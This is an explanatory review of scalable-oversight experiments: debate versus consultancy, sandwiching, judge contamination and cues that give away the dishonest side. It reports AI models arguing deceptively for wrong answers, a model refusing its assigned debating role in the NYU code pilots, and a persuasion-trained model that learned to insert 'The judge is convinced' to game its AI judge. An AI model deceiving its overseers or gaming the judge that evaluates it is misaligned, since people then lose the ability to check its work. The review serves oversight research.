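| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human speakers, judges were ten points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). If the two protocols were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. The result barely changed when the researchers adjusted for differences between judges (p = 0.0487). From the debaters' ratings of the questions, the researchers estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy, because some QuALITY questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

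No difference was detected between the protocols when GPT-4 was the speaker. GPT-4 argued poorly. In debates it quoted about 127 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for human debaters, and it often repeated quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, fooling the judge 13% of the time as a dishonest consultant, compared with 40% for humans in the same role.

Michael and colleagues also examined the human sessions that ended in a wrong verdict. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater did not use important evidence when it was needed, and in a third of them the judge stopped too soon. They argue that stronger speakers would make the problem in consultancy worse and the problems in debate better, which would widen debate's lead.

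Judges had much more practice with debates than with consultancies, which weakens the comparison even if no answers leaked. The researchers did not introduce consultancy until June 2023, or AI speakers until July, and participants joined and left during the study.

### Recruiting judges and allocating questions

A judge recruited for an experiment on a specialist subject may already know the subject. Recchia and colleagues asked their 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom, about any experience with medicine, law or invented languages, and included the answers in their statistical analysis. None of these clearly predicted who would do well. When the experiment uses a text hidden from the judge, researchers only need to ask whether the judge has read it.

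A judge who starts out ignorant of a story learns about it from the first debate. The schoolteacher who judged why the dam leaked will already know the answer if next asked whether replacing the gate seal stopped the leak. Allowing only one question per story prevents this but leaves far fewer questions. Khan and colleagues had 691 questions for their AI judges but only 200 for human judges, because each story could appear only once in the human set.

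Changing the story doesn't help if the questions share a subject. A judge who has worked through one question about hearsay evidence will probably find the next one easier. Michael and colleagues warn that outside hidden-text tasks, judges will become more familiar with a topic as they continue. In Recchia and colleagues' study, each participant answered 48 questions over several weeks, or about 16 hours of research at 20 minutes per question. Randomising the question order separately for each participant kept this learning from favouring particular questions, but participants still knew more by the end.

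Judges can also learn the habits of the people who write the questions. In the 2023 study, judges had to identify the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, and the researchers explained to them how the questions had been produced. Because judges learned the right answer after every session, an experienced judge could have begun to recognise typical wrong answers, even for an unfamiliar story.

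The surest protection is to use each judge only once, as Carro et al. and Liu et al. did. This takes hundreds of judges, none of whom gets to improve with practice. A professional overseer would have plenty of practice, so these experiments may underestimate what a protocol can achieve. Experimenters also usually recruit these judges online, where they have little control over what the judges do during the session.

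### Search engines and repeat participants

Public datasets are convenient, but judges may be able to look up the answers. A judge who pasted one of the debaters' quotations into a search engine would probably find the full Project Gutenberg story. Liu and colleagues took their detective stories from an existing public collection, so a participant might have looked up or remembered who the culprit was.

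Payment affects how tempted judges are to look up the answer. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour regardless of their scores, but also ranked them on a leaderboard. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50, plus a 50-cent bonus for naming the true culprit. Such a bonus encourages careful reading, but it also rewards looking up the solution.

People may also take the same study twice. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a study of how people use AI to prepare for negotiations, excluded anyone who left midway and rejoined, was identified by the recruitment platform as returning, or reported having taken part before. Oversight experiments need the same checks, particularly if they reuse questions from a pilot, because former participants may remember the answers.

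### Judges who consult a chatbot

Chatbots are a more serious problem than search engines, because they can often answer questions that nobody has published. When Carro and colleagues gave their specialist questions to five commercial models without any debate, the models were right about 85% to 93% of the time. Human judges were right only 57.6% of the time after reading a debate, so a judge who asked a chatbot would have done far better.

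A new, unpublished text offers partial protection. The chatbot has no access to the text, but the judge can still paste in the debate and ask who won. If the judge does this, the answer hasn't leaked, but the experiment no longer measures human judgement.

Researchers have recently tried to measure how often online participants use chatbots. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran a five-minute survey on the recruitment platforms Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) recorded keystrokes in three Prolific studies and looked for answers that were too long for the amount of typing. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues,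 2026) used more direct evidence. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly with records of 712,930 completed studies.

| Source | Platform and period | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | 8% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | 83.7% of participants |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, May–July 2025 | About 9% of participants, despite measures to deter it |
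| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022–February 2026 | 1% of submissions; 68% of workers at least once |

The figures for Prolific conflict less than they seem to, because many people have used a chatbot at some point but few do so often. The busiest 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the cases that Sehgal and colleagues found. Use also depends on the kind of task. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a 2024 survey of Prolific participants in which about a third reported using language models for open-ended questions.

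None of these studies looked at people judging debates. The 1% average is probably too low for debate judges, because Sehgal and colleagues found more chatbot use in longer and better-paid studies, and judging a debate is slow and often well paid. Their figure also covers only ChatGPT, while about three-quarters of the people who donated histories regularly used another AI service. But they studied only regular ChatGPT users, so the estimate could be too high for Prolific as a whole.

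Suppose judges get 60% of questions right on their own and a chatbot gets 90% right. If 1% of the judges copy the chatbot's answer, measured accuracy rises to 60.3%. If 9% do, it rises to 62.7%, which is tolerable in most experiments. At the rate found on Mechanical Turk, it would rise to about 85% and mostly reflect the chatbot's accuracy.

Chatbot use also makes differences between protocols look smaller. If 9% of judges in both arms ignore the arguments and copy the same chatbot, a true ten-point lead for debate shrinks to about nine points. In simulations by Asher and colleagues, effects similarly shrank by 10%, and the required number of participants grew by up to 30%. The distortion could be worse if judges use chatbots more in one arm than the other. Consultancies took more rounds than debates in the 2023 study, so bored judges might turn to a chatbot more often in that arm and make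 consultancy look better than it is.

People who use chatbots can score higher or lower than those who don't. The participants flagged by Asher and colleagues outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. But in the survey by Xu and Malkin, only 67% of suspected users passed a simple multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without much attention. Judges who did the same would lower the measured accuracy.

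### Preventing and detecting chatbot use

The simplest precaution is to ask judges not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recchia and colleagues also relied on an instruction. Their participants' final accuracy was 73% to 74%, slightly below the 75% of the GPT-4 model whose answers they were checking. This doesn't suggest they had help from a better chatbot, but it can't rule it out.

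Participants rarely face a penalty for ignoring such an instruction. Among submissions with a payment decision, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 in which people had used ChatGPT against the study's instructions. The researchers running those studies paid for all 60.

Experimenters can make copying harder. The negotiation study blocked copying, pasting, dragging and the right-click menu on its task screens. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes similar measures, along with full-screen mode and a quiz on the study's AI policy, but acknowledges that participants could still use a second device. Blocking can also backfire. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open-ended questions. Some seemed to have switched off the survey's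 tracking code. Xu and Malkin therefore advise leaving copying enabled and recording it.

Most detection methods depend on written answers, but a judge who only chooses between A and B never needs to paste anything into the study. About half of the AI-assisted submissions found by Sehgal and colleagues included choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, yet Prolific's detector for AI-assisted answers checks only open-ended questions. A judge who photographs the screen with a phone leaves even less evidence. Switching browser tabs is a weak signal, because people do it for many reasons. Asking judges at the end whether they used AI is easy but unreliable, since none of the 150 Prolific participants in the study by Xu and Malkin admitted to it.

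An experimenter can partly solve this problem by requiring a typed explanation with each verdict and logging keystrokes. Recording when a judge copies a long stretch of the debate would also help, because judges have little innocent reason to do this. For experiments where a few cheats could change the conclusion, Xu and Malkin suggest recording participants' screens or using a locked-down browser like those universities use for exams. Experimenters could also bring a small number of judges into a supervised room. On large platforms, excluding the heaviest users may be more effective. Without the top 5% of workers, the rate Sehgal and colleagues found would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%, but experimenters would need a way to identify these workers in advance.

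AI agents can also complete a whole study without a person. According to Sehgal and colleagues, they make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports one exception, a company where a detection tool flagged around 16% of 400 responses. Prolific built the tool and funded the study. In a test, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and all 124 completed by people.

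A plain request not to use AI may work better on agents than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tried three commercial browser agents on a version of their survey that included this request. Gemini and Claude never completed the survey. Perplexity completed it in 7 of 30 attempts, each time ticking a box stating that it could not guarantee to avoid AI.

### Memorised answers in AI judges

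Using language models as judges instead of people avoids some of these difficulties and costs much less. Carro and colleagues collected over 75,000 verdicts from models, compared with 507 from people. Experimenters can easily deny a model access to the internet, but they cannot remove what it learned in training. Michael and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 had been trained on the stories they used. This did not matter when GPT-4 was a debater, because debaters are supposed to have access to the story, but with GPT-4 as the judge, its training might have given away the answer.

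This does not always happen. When Khan and colleagues gave models only the QuALITY question and two answers, the models chose correctly 48% of the time, so they evidently remembered little of use. But that result applies to models from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges and new sets of questions need their own tests.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions that Bowman and colleagues had used in their 2022 sandwiching experiment, and classed 13.8% of the questions as contaminated. Changing the wording lowered the accuracy of six models by 7 points on average, and by almost 20 points in law and ethics, so the models had apparently relied in part on familiar phrasing. But a model that understands the subject can still answer a reworded question, so rewording can't create an ignorant judge.

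Instructing a model to be ignorant doesn't solve the problem either. Carro and colleagues told half of their AI judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and the other half to hold a false one. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time with the true belief and 13% of the time with the false one. Neither group resembled a person who doesn't know the answer, even though their combined average of 52% looks like guessing.

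Memorised answers would do more harm in training than in an experiment. If an AI judge can identify the correct answer from memory, its verdict depends less on what the debaters write, and the debaters have less to gain from exposing a lie. Michael and colleagues suggest training the judge to predict human verdicts instead of correct answers, but they are not sure that this would be enough. Using a story written after the judge's training ended, and kept off the internet, would at least prevent the judge from remembering it.

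## When judges already know some of the answers

Except in hidden-text tasks, most judges already know some of the answers. In the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working alone got 57% of exam questions right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With help from a language model they got 75%, well above the model's own score. A later reanalysis suggests that some of this gain came from what the participants already knew, which makes the result weaker evidence of successful oversight of an unreliable model than it first appeared.

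### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI and split them into two groups of five. One group answered four-choice questions from MMLU, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other answered QuALITY questions about stories of around 5,000 words. They could see the story but had only five minutes for a task that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes of reading.

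In each group, one person working alone did far better than the rest and beat the model. On MMLU, that person scored 84% while the other four averaged 57%, and on QuALITY the scores were 89% and 49%. The researchers excluded both people from the results because sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can supply. They could not rule out cheating, but thought the two were probably unusually good at trivia and speed-reading.

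The other participants answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, then a different 100 without it. They could question the assistant however they liked and could reset the conversation, which cleared its memory of what it had said.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
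| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a scoring model picked the version to use. People working with the model still scored about ten points higher than this method on both tasks.

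Bowman and colleagues attributed the gain to how participants questioned the model. On MMLU, participants learned to trust its facts but distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before asking about the whole question. They also put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, with a reset in between, to see whether it contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

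The researchers did not consider this a finished oversight method. Participants sometimes believed false claims that were stated confidently, and even when the combined vote gave an answer to an MMLU question 99% confidence, that answer was right only 81% of the time. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers could not. They seem to have learned little from this feedback, since their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

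### Shorter conversations, better answers

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that longer conversations on MMLU were less likely to end in a correct answer, the opposite of what one might expect if careful questioning produced the gain. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong (p = 0.013). Each extra message lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 7%, roughly the difference between 75% and 74% accuracy. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. Those who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right.

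Bowman's team also repeated the experiment with a stronger model, and the pattern was more pronounced. Recchia and colleagues report an average of 3.61 messages before correct answers and 5.80 before wrong ones, with each extra message lowering the odds of a correct answer by about 15%. On QuALITY, conversation length made no detectable difference in either version. The averages in the original experiment were almost identical, at 4.53 and 4.54 messages.

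Recchia and colleagues suggest that many MMLU participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Participants would then have short conversations and give correct answers on the questions they knew. This strategy would be of little use on QuALITY, because participants would not already know the plots of its obscure stories.

### The arithmetic of answering or deferring

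Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest. They guess about 15 of the other 60 correctly, for a score of 55%. A model gets 70% right, and its mistakes are unrelated to what the person knows. If the person answers the 40 questions they know and copies the model on the other 60, 42 of the copied answers are correct. Together they score 82%, higher than either scores alone.

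The person has not checked anything the model wrote. The model would have got 30 questions wrong, and the person avoided 12 of those mistakes because they already knew the answers. They accepted the model's wrong answers to the other 18.

If k is the share of questions the person knows and m is the model's accuracy, then

joint accuracy = k + (1 − k) × m

and the person adds k × (1 − m) to the model's score. This contribution shrinks as the model improves, even though the person knows as much as before:

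| Model alone | Person and model | Added by the person |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 12 points |
| 80% | 88% | 8 points |
| 90% | 94% | 4 points |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 points |

The real decline is probably faster, because questions that are easy for people tend to be easy for models too. Suppose the 70% model gets 90% of the questions the person can answer right and only 57% of the others. The joint score is then 74%, and the person adds 4 points instead of 12. If the model gets every question the person can answer right, this strategy adds nothing, even if the model gets many of the others wrong.

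The strategy also requires people to know which answers they know. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a mathematical result that a rule for combining a person's and a machine's answers generally cannot beat both if it uses only their overall accuracies. A person who is sure of particular answers has information that such a rule lacks. But if that confidence is misplaced, the strategy can do worse than copying the model every time. Someone who keeps 40 answers but gets only 26 right would score 68% with the 70% model.

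The formula fits the 2022 MMLU result well. Participants who scored 57.2% alone would have known about 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. With help from a model that was also right 57.2% of the time, they should have scored about 76%, and they scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since using the best-prompted model's 65.6% raises the prediction to 80%. Knowledge is also rarely all or nothing, because people can often rule out one or two options. On QuALITY, where the strategy shouldn't apply, the formula predicts 72%, not far below the observed 77%. The calculation therefore shows only that participants could have produced the whole MMLU gain by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

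### Question difficulty as another explanation

The message counts are inconclusive too. A careful judge who checked everything would also finish easy questions quickly, spend longer on hard ones, and get more of the hard ones wrong. Long conversations would then be associated with wrong answers even if every message helped.

The lack of a pattern on QuALITY does not settle this, because the five-minute limit restricted how long conversations about hard questions could grow. A better test would compare people who answered the same question, which is possible because all four participants in a group saw the same 100 questions. If those who asked more did worse, the question's difficulty could not be the reason. The published analysis instead pools 399 MMLU conversations and treats them as independent, although they came from only four people. This probably makes the result look more certain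 than it is.

Pure deferral also doesn't fully explain the transcripts. Asking the model for an answer takes only one message, but participants sent more than four on average even when they ended up right, so they were clearly doing more than copying. It is unclear from the transcripts how much of this helped.

### An experiment with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues then tried to make prior knowledge less useful. They recruited 192 people on Prolific and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. Participants recorded their answer and how likely they thought it was to be right. They then questioned GPT-3.5 and could revise their answer. Half of them first read a short argument by the model for each option, which amounted to a debate with one turn per side.

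People were right 55% of the time before getting any help. The researchers gave each person four questions, chosen so that the model got exactly three right when asked directly. After talking to the model, people who had not read the paired arguments scored 69%, significantly below the model's 75% (p = 0.003). Those who had read them scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model. The planned test found no overall benefit from the arguments. They seemed to help when the model's original answer was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

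These results match what the formula predicts. A score of 55% on two-choice questions implies that people knew only about 10% of the answers, so using the strategy perfectly would have added just 2.5 points to the model's score. Even when people said they were doing more than guessing, they were right only 60% of the time, so they would have done better to copy the model on those questions too.

The experiment can't prove that prior knowledge caused the 2022 gain, because the model, the subjects and the number of options were also different, and these participants spent a median of seven minutes on each question in a single session. Some of them did catch the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's original answer had been wrong. In 40, the person drew out a contradiction, pieced together useful information,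 or both. In another 20, the model argued for the correct answer this time. It may also have argued for wrong answers on questions it had previously got right, which could explain part of the 69%.

People working with AI often do worse than the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis, finds that people with AI outperform people alone by about half a standard deviation. In studies that also tested the AI alone, however, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone. The studies vary widely, but the 2022 experiment was unusual because people with AI beat both.

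### Evidence against pure deferral

Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that people working with AI do more than copy it. They draw on an earlier study that measured people's ability to solve problems alone and with AI. People improved with AI even on questions it could not solve alone, where copying its usual answer would not have helped. Those who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on the ones the AI could solve.

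An AI that fails a question alone may still answer it correctly when a person words it differently. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, tested people on 396 MMLU questions with GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. People working with a model sometimes correctly answered questions that the model alone got right in less than 10% of 50 attempts. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had given the person the right answer. The person may have contributed by asking a better question, but could then have copied the reply.

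Riedl and Rosas also count it as a joint achievement when an AI prompts people to recall something they could not produce alone. That is reasonable in a study of teamwork, but an oversight experiment has to separate prompted recall from checking, because recall depends on what the person already knows and will stop helping once questions go beyond what people know.

### Recording answers before assistance

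Bowman and colleagues used different questions for the assisted and unassisted conditions, so readers cannot tell from their data which of the assisted questions each participant could already answer. Dropping the two highest scorers did not solve this, because the remaining participants still knew many of the answers. The simplest fix is to have judges record an answer and a probability for each question before they get any help, as Recchia and colleagues did in this experiment and in a later one with 106 people.

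Answering alone first has little effect on the final score. Chang and colleagues had some participants answer each question alone before using the AI, while others went straight to the AI. With GPT-4o, the two groups' accuracy with AI differed by at most three points in each of five subjects. With a weaker model, those who answered first scored two to six points higher in all five. Answering first may help a little, so judges in every arm of an experiment should do it.

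If judges answer each question before seeing the AI's help, experimenters can score the questions they already knew separately from the ones they didn't. Among the *ChatBench* participants who answered first, AI help corrected 54% of their wrong answers and made 10% of their right answers wrong. The corrections don't show that anyone checked the AI's reasoning. In a pilot, 63 of 66 corrections matched the AI's answer.

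Experimenters therefore also need to record what the model answers when asked directly, preferably several times because its answers vary. In the example where the person knows the answers to 40 questions, the model is right on 42 of the remaining questions and wrong on 18. Those 18 are the most informative. A judge who answers the questions they know and otherwise defers to the model will get all 18 wrong. A judge who can detect the model's errors will get some of the 18 right without getting many of the 42 wrong. Experimenters need to check both numbers, because a judge who overruled the model at random would also get a few of the 18 right, but would get more of the 42 wrong.

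Judges working alone get some answers right by luck, so experimenters should use the judges' stated probabilities to help decide which questions count as known. Statistical corrections for prior knowledge also exist, but they work better when judges' answers are recorded in advance. Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether a protocol beats simple deference to the model. For a stricter comparison, experimenters could also use the recorded answers to calculate what each judge would have scored by keeping every confident answer and copying the model on the rest. In the example, that score is 82%, so a protocol that brought the judge to 80% would beat both the judge alone and the model alone but provide no evidence that the judge had checked the model's answers.

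## Removing cues that reveal which side is right

A judge who knows nothing about the subject can still find the right answer from how the two sides behave, without reading their arguments. Suppose the schoolteacher in the dam example notices that the debater defending the gate seal takes ten minutes over each speech, while the other takes four. Finding evidence for a false claim takes longer, so the teacher picks the faster debater and is right.

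Even an imperfect cue can matter. If the dishonest side writes the longer speech in 65% of debates, a judge who always picks the side with the shorter speech is right 65% of the time. Some judges start with such rules, and others learn them during the experiment. The judges in the 2023 debate study saw the correct answer after every session, so they could have learned any cue that the experimenters had missed.

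### Timing, length and layout

Response time is the easiest cue to remove. In a debate, the software can release both speeches together, as it did for Michael and colleagues. Consultancy has only one speaker, but the software can show every reply after the same delay. Experimenters can also prepare whole debates in advance, as Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did. Judges then have no response times to notice, but they also cannot ask questions.

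Speeches need a minimum length as well as a maximum. Carro and colleagues capped each speech at 100 words, mainly to hold judges' attention. But a debater with little evidence may still stop at 60 words, which could reveal that its side is weaker. Experimenters could ask for 90 to 100 words and have the model rewrite any speech outside that range.

Differences in layout and tone often come from the prompts. If only the dishonest side's instructions include advice on misleading people, that side will probably write differently. Giving both sides the same prompt prevents this, and converting speeches to plain text removes headings and bullet points. Neither step removes differences that arise because one side has the harder job.

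In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for assigned answers to reasoning questions in conversations with nearly 600 people. Models defending correct answers used mathematics and scientific principles more often, while those defending wrong answers more often began by granting the other person's point, with phrases like "I get why you'd think that, but". Mathematics can be a legitimate reason to believe a speaker. The polite opening has no bearing on the question, but a judge who noticed the pattern could use it to guess which answers were wrong.

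### Speaking order and equal assignments

In a sequential debate, the second speaker in each round has read the first speaker's argument and gets the last word. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that an AI judge favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings of models. When both debaters write at the same time, experimenters can show the same debate in both orders. Carro and colleagues did this in their 2026 experiment, turning 100 questions into 200 debates. Sequential debates can't be reordered this way because each reply depends on the speech before it, so experimenters have to rerun them with the roles reversed.

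Favoring one speaking position helps judges find the right answer only if the honest side usually speaks in that position. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, people were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order never changed within a story. The honest side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier.

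Consultants should also defend correct and incorrect answers equally often. Assigning sides by coin toss roughly achieves this in a large study, but a small study can easily end up with seven honest consultants out of ten. Experimenters can fix the split in advance, preferably across the whole study instead of for each judge, because a judge who expects two honest and two dishonest consultants, and learns the answer after each session, can work out whether the last one is honest without reading its argument. Even better, they can run every question twice, with the consultant defending a different answer each time, as Carro and colleagues did in 2026. Honest and dishonest consultants then argue about the same questions, so neither group gets easier ones.

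### The NYU code debates

Refusals and clumsy lies are much harder to remove, and they ended a project at New York University. The researchers wanted to test debate on judges who lacked understanding as well as information. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five people who could not program had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce from a given input. They could see the code and use a search engine. In each pilot, every judge took part in two debates and two consultancies.

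| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Questions | Easier | Harder |
| Correct verdicts in debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts in consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average probability given to the correct answer with an honest consultant | 84% | 66% |
| Average probability given to the correct answer with a dishonest consultant | 80% | 88% |

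While preparing the pilots, the researchers tried giving the two sides different prompts, but this always produced large, detectable differences in style or formatting. Even after they switched to identical prompts, the dishonest side revealed itself. One question was how many sentences in the text "Hello world" begin with the word "I". A consultant defending the answer 1 appealed to the "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic of the code, and the judge took this as a sign that the consultant had no evidence. In another session, a debater admitted that its answer was implausible.

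Claude 3 Opus refused to defend a wrong answer if anything in the prompt suggested misleading the judge. On easy questions it often refused or switched sides. Harder questions reduced the problem, but the honest side also made more mistakes on them. The dishonest side was also given a doctored record of the code running so that it could cite concrete details, but this helped only slightly.

Some judges engaged with the substance, and one worked through a calculation step by step. Others relied on the speaker's manner. One judge believed a consultant because it repeated the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. That consultant was right, but one persisting in a lie would have behaved the same way.

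Ten verdicts per protocol are far too few to show whether debate or consultancy works better. The second pilot's consultancies were also unbalanced, with eight honest consultants and two dishonest ones. Judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 70% across all ten consultancies, and only that split fits both this figure and the averages in the table. A judge who believed every consultant would have got 8 out of 10 verdicts right.

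The researchers dropped the project mainly because the models argued too poorly for wrong answers on easy questions, and both sides made too many mistakes on harder ones. They thought the high scores in consultancy meant that no model in the experiment could fool a non-expert, so the experiment could not test a defence against one that could. They therefore did not count the result as a failure of debate.

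### Consultants that lie badly

Michael and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with GPT-4. Their judges were right in 87% of sessions with a dishonest AI consultant and only 74% with an honest one, although a lying consultant is supposed to make judging harder. The researchers suggest that judges either caught GPT-4 in a bad lie or got it to make a good argument for the other answer. Either would reveal which side it had to defend. An honest consultant gives no such sign, so the judge may keep doubting it.

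There were only 76 of these sessions. If they were split about evenly, chance would produce a 13-point gap roughly one time in seven. The contrast with human consultants is more reliable, since people defending a wrong answer fooled the judge three times as often as GPT-4 did. A consultant that lies poorly makes consultancy look safe and leaves debate little to improve on, which may be why the study found no difference between the protocols with AI speakers.

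Newer models are often better at lying. Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI persuaders explicitly gave up their assigned position in 8% of conversations where it was wrong, but in only one of the 1,467 where it was right. A judge who saw a model give up its position could therefore be almost certain that the position was wrong. GPT-4.5 made all of these concessions, while GPT-5 made none in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the six questions that caused the most trouble before testing GPT-5, but GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of its wrong-side conversations even on the remaining questions.

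Earlier models can also lie skillfully. In an experiment described in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), persuaders tried to influence people taking a quiz for a reward. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans with an incentive to succeed at persuading people to choose both right and wrong answers.

Before recruiting judges, experimenters should test how well a model defends wrong answers. The NYU team suggested using a model that has not been trained against lying, or training one specifically to mislead. In 2026, Carro and colleagues took the simpler measure of requiring each debater to keep to a consistent line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards saying the same thing in different words.

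Discarding sessions in which a model concedes is risky. Jones and colleagues point out that a model may concede because the person argued well, so the discarded sessions could include some of the best judging. It is safer to generate trial arguments beforehand and drop a question from every arm if the model won't defend both answers. This catches only some concessions, since about four fifths of the AI concessions in their study came after the first message.

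### Whether insincerity shows in the writing

Cues would be harder to remove if insincere writing had a recognisable style. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) tested this on arguments people wrote in German and English. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted its writer's beliefs, whether or not it was factually correct. Supposed signs of lying, such as shorter texts and fewer uses of "I", were almost unrelated to deception. Software that detected lies well in other datasets did little better than guessing on this one. The researchers think that earlier successes came mostly from quirks in how the texts were collected.

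This suggests that the cues in AI debates come more from the difficulty of defending a false claim, or from how developers trained the model, than from insincerity. But people wrote those arguments, so the same may not hold for models.

Carro and colleagues (2025) asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, repeating and rewording the questions, and kept the 145 on which every model held a stable view. The models then debated each other in front of an AI judge, sometimes defending their own view and sometimes the opposite one. All four were more persuasive when defending their own view. But when another AI judge compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those that went against the model's view as clearer and more relevant.

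Carro and colleagues interpret the first result as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. They suggest that arguing against a belief may produce more elaborate arguments, which would explain the second result. But the judge's own views could also explain the first result. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same position on a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of who was arguing. If models have similar moral views because of similar training, a debater defending its own view was often defending the judge's view too, and sincerity may have made no difference. Since these questions had no correct answers, the study could not measure whether judges found the truth.

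### Rhetoric that helps either side

A cue points towards the right answer, so it makes judges look more accurate than they are. Rhetoric such as technical jargon can instead help either side, so it raises accuracy if the honest side is the better speaker and lowers it if the dishonest side is.

Liu and colleagues designed their detective-story experiment to measure this kind of influence. They rewrote the later speeches of either the honest or the dishonest side in one of four ways: adding jargon, using logical fallacies, lengthening the speeches with an extra supporting reason, or rearranging them so that early information would dominate the judge's thinking. Across all 369 participants, the changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically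 significant on its own.

Average accuracy can completely hide this effect. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time when neither side uses the trick. With a shift of 8.6 points, they would be right 68.6% of the time when the honest side uses it and 51.4% when the dishonest side does. If each side uses it equally often, the average stays at 60%, but a model trained on these verdicts would still learn that the trick helps win debates.

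The 8.6-point shift comes from debates that Liu and colleagues had screened. They tested each manipulated version on six AI judges, kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and regenerated it otherwise. If people and AI judges have similar weaknesses, 8.6 points is probably too high for these techniques in general. However, a model trained to win debates would go through a much longer selection process, so its rhetoric might be even more effective.

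The researchers also left the opponent's speeches unchanged when they rewrote the manipulated side. This isolated the effect of the rewrite, but the opponent never answered the new version and so could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. The study therefore shows that judges are susceptible to rhetoric within a debate, but not how well a responsive opponent would protect them. Recognising the manipulation may help judges resist it, since the 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, participants were asked which side was manipulated only after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

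Models can also discover such tricks without instruction. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a model that was trained to persuade an AI judge, with no opponent, and learned to add comments such as "The judge is convinced". Blinding cannot remove this kind of influence, because the judge has to read the speeches.

### A leak or a real advantage of truth

Irving and colleagues based their case for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. On that view, judges ought to notice when dishonest debaters contradict themselves and run out of evidence, and an experiment that hides these failures removes what debate is supposed to exploit. The NYU researchers took the opposite view of their own pilots. Michael and colleagues also thought that GPT-4 might lie badly partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest, and a deceptive future system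 might not share that training.

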